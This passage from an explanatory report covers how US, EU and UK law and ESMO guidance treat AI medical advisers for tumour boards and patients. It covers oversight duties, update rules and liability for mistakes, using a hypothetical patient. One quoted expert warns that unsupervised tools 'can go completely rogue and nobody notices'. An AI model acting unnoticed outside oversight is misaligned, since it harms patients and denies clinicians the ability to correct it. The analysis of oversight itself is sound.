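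A device that needs this kind of certification and uses AI is also a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias and override its recommendations. The hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

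A tumour board could meet these requirements fairly easily and still accept most of the adviser's mistakes. The dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were free to reject CORA's answers, but their final answers were right in only about a third of the cases it got wrong. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The adviser still has to comply with device law.

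Device law may change too. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision that would put some software in lower risk classes and stop most of the AI Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to medical devices. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal before it becomes law, so a developer planning a product for 2028 cannot be sure which oversight rules will apply.

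Updates are a more immediate problem for a generalist model. In the US, a developer can describe certain future changes in its application, and the FDA approves them together with the device. EU device law has no explicit equivalent, and the developer must return to the notified body when a change affects safety or the intended purpose. If the supplier of the underlying model replaces it every few months, the adviser's developer may have to keep using an old version or repeat part of the assessment each time.

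### The British position

British law also treats the adviser as a medical device. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) sets the requirements and issues guidance, while separate organisations certify products above the lowest risk class. The MHRA has helped write principles for approving planned updates in advance and intends to introduce a system for doing so. In September 2025, it set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in health care.

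The MHRA's test programme, AI Airlock, lets developers and regulators try out AI devices, and ways of regulating them, under controlled conditions. It was in its second phase when Freyer and colleagues described it in March 2026. Such a programme would suit the tumour board adviser, because the MHRA could watch how physicians use the adviser before deciding what evidence to require. However, taking part does not replace certification. Physicians at a few closely watched hospitals may also check the adviser's output more carefully than physicians elsewhere would later.

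### What professional bodies recommend

The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published its own recommendations for language models in 2025. Wong, Verlingue and colleagues (2025), in *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice*, describe how 20 experts reviewed the literature and reached agreement by the Delphi method, in which participants respond to statements over several rounds. They divided the uses into three types:

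- Type 1 tools speak to patients. They should complement professional advice and form part of a care pathway that professionals supervise.
- Type 2 tools support health professionals. They need systematic validation, transparency and continuous monitoring.
- Type 3 systems work in the background of a hospital, and the same three requirements apply to them.

The tumour board adviser is a type 2 tool. Software that extracts facts from Ruth's records overnight could be type 3, though its mistakes would reach the same meeting.

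ESMO's position is stricter than the American exemption on validation. To qualify for the exemption, a developer should describe how it validated the software, but the FDA does not check the results before sale. ESMO wants systematic validation as well as human oversight, so the physician's review does not replace evidence. ESMO's recommendations have no legal force of their own, but an American hospital could adopt them as conditions for buying an exempt product.

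In The Cancer Letter's *ESMO publishes guidances on AI tools for clinicians, patients, and researchers*, one of the experts gave a blunter reason for oversight, saying that without it, the tools "can go completely rogue and nobody notices". Stephen Gilbert and Jakob Nikolas Kather, who helped write the 2024 proposal for generalist models, also helped write the guidance, so the agreement between the two documents is not entirely independent support for keeping a physician in the loop.

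The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle several kinds of data, covers all of medicine and is addressed largely to governments and developers. It recommends that developers design such models for well-defined tasks, which fits poorly with a generalist adviser. It also recommends that independent parties audit widely used models after release, which would help with errors that no single board could see.

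### When the model speaks to patients

The company could instead sell the same model as a junior provider that asks Ruth about her tiredness, tells her what might be wrong and advises her whether to see a doctor. In the United States, the model would then lose the exemption, which covers only recommendations to health professionals. The FDA may still choose not to enforce device rules for some low-risk patient software, but software that advises on a possible cancer is unlikely to be in that group.

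A slightly different design might still qualify for the exemption. The version of AMIE that withholds individual advice sends its diagnosis and plan to a physician, so its developer could argue that it supports a professional. That argument would be much weaker for the version in the Boston clinic, which showed possible diagnoses to patients.

Software that advises Ruth's family doctor may also escape regulation. The FDA would not enforce device rules for a product that tells a clinician whether a patient with chronic back pain should see a spine surgeon. It would regulate the same product as a device if the back pain followed an accident, because the patient might need immediate treatment. A program that advised the doctor to refer Ruth for a colonoscopy looks more like the first case. It could then influence thousands of referral decisions, including decisions not to refer, without FDA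 review.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA, in its August discussion paper, is also considering whether patient-facing software functions carry more risk than those for professionals. Patients usually cannot check the output. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that a developer could not lower the risk rating just by adding "talk to your doctor" or avoiding words such as "recommend".

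The FDA would also look at whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction to stay at home. Sending too many people to hospital would count as a failure too.

The duties change less in Europe, where both versions are medical devices from the start:

| | Adviser to the tumour board | Junior provider that speaks to patients |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Exempt if it meets all four conditions | Device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules for low-risk functions |
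| EU | Device, and high-risk under the AI Act | The same, and patients must know they are talking to an AI |
| UK | Device | Device |
| ESMO | Validation, transparency and monitoring | Part of a supervised care pathway |

Derraz and colleagues thought that chatbots on the EU market in 2024 that offered medical advice to patients were probably illegal, because their makers had not obtained the necessary approval. Disclaimers complicate enforcement, because a company can state that its chatbot is not for medical use while millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The junior provider's developer could not use that defence, because it sells the product for medical use.

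Permission to sell a device also does not determine who may practise medicine. In the United States, the states license clinicians and decide who can prescribe, which is why Doctronic needed an agreement with Utah. A junior provider that ordered Ruth's colonoscopy by itself might need similar permission, even with FDA clearance.

### Who is liable for a mistake

If the adviser recommends a drug that damages Ruth's heart, her claim against the surgeon or oncologist would usually depend on whether they acted as a competent physician would have. Agreeing with the software would not be enough to show that they did. Few courts have applied this standard to advice from a language model, so the following table shows how ordinary negligence rules would probably apply.

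| What the physician does | Likely legal position if Ruth is harmed |
|---|---|
| Follows advice that a competent physician would have rejected | Probably liable, and the software's recommendation is a weak defence |
| Follows unusual advice after checking the evidence | Uncertain, and depends on whether other experts would support the choice |
| Rejects good advice but gives an accepted treatment | Probably not liable under today's standards |
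| Rejects good advice and gives substandard treatment | Probably liable, and the log may help Ruth's case |

The rules therefore favour accepted treatment, whatever the AI adviser recommends. This protects patients from strange suggestions, but it also gives physicians a reason to ignore the adviser when its advice is better than usual practice. This could change if most boards start using AI advisers. Ruth's lawyer might then argue that a competent board would have consulted one, or would have had a good reason for rejecting its advice.

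Ruth would also have to show that the mistake caused her injury. If the board would have chosen the same drug without the adviser, the adviser's bad advice made no difference. A board that records its own decision before looking at the adviser's, as the Manipal board did with Watson, would leave much clearer evidence of whether the advice changed the decision. Physicians may not welcome this practice, because it would also record every time they replaced a good plan with a worse one.

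Responsibility within the board is harder to divide. The pathologist may have had no reason to question a chemotherapy drug, and the oncologist may have relied on a summary that left out Ruth's heart trouble. The hospital could be liable for its employees' negligence, and perhaps for its own if it bought an unsuitable product, failed to train staff or allowed an update without checking it. These failures may be easier to prove than one physician's failure to notice a bad recommendation in three minutes.

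A new EU directive changes the developer's liability for defective products. It expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can sometimes presume a defect if technical complexity makes it extremely difficult to prove. Ruth would still have to show that a defect was likely, and one wrong answer does not necessarily make an adviser defective. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so negligence claims still depend largely on national law.

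In the United States, courts have not settled when software counts as a product for this purpose. Decision support software is exempt from regulatory review only if the developer intends physicians to review the advice and not rely primarily on it. If physicians accept a bad recommendation, the developer can use this condition to argue in court that they used the software wrongly. Ruth's lawyer could answer that the developer knew how little time boards have, especially if it advertised the software as a way to save time.

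This defence is weaker for a junior provider that patients consult directly. American courts often accept that a manufacturer has met its duty to warn if it informed the physician, who then advises the patient. When Ruth reads in a model's reply that she is only overworked, no physician is advising her. The developer therefore faces a greater risk from her claim, unless it has arranged for a supervising physician to sign off on the conversation. A court would then have to decide how much of the transcript that physician should have read.
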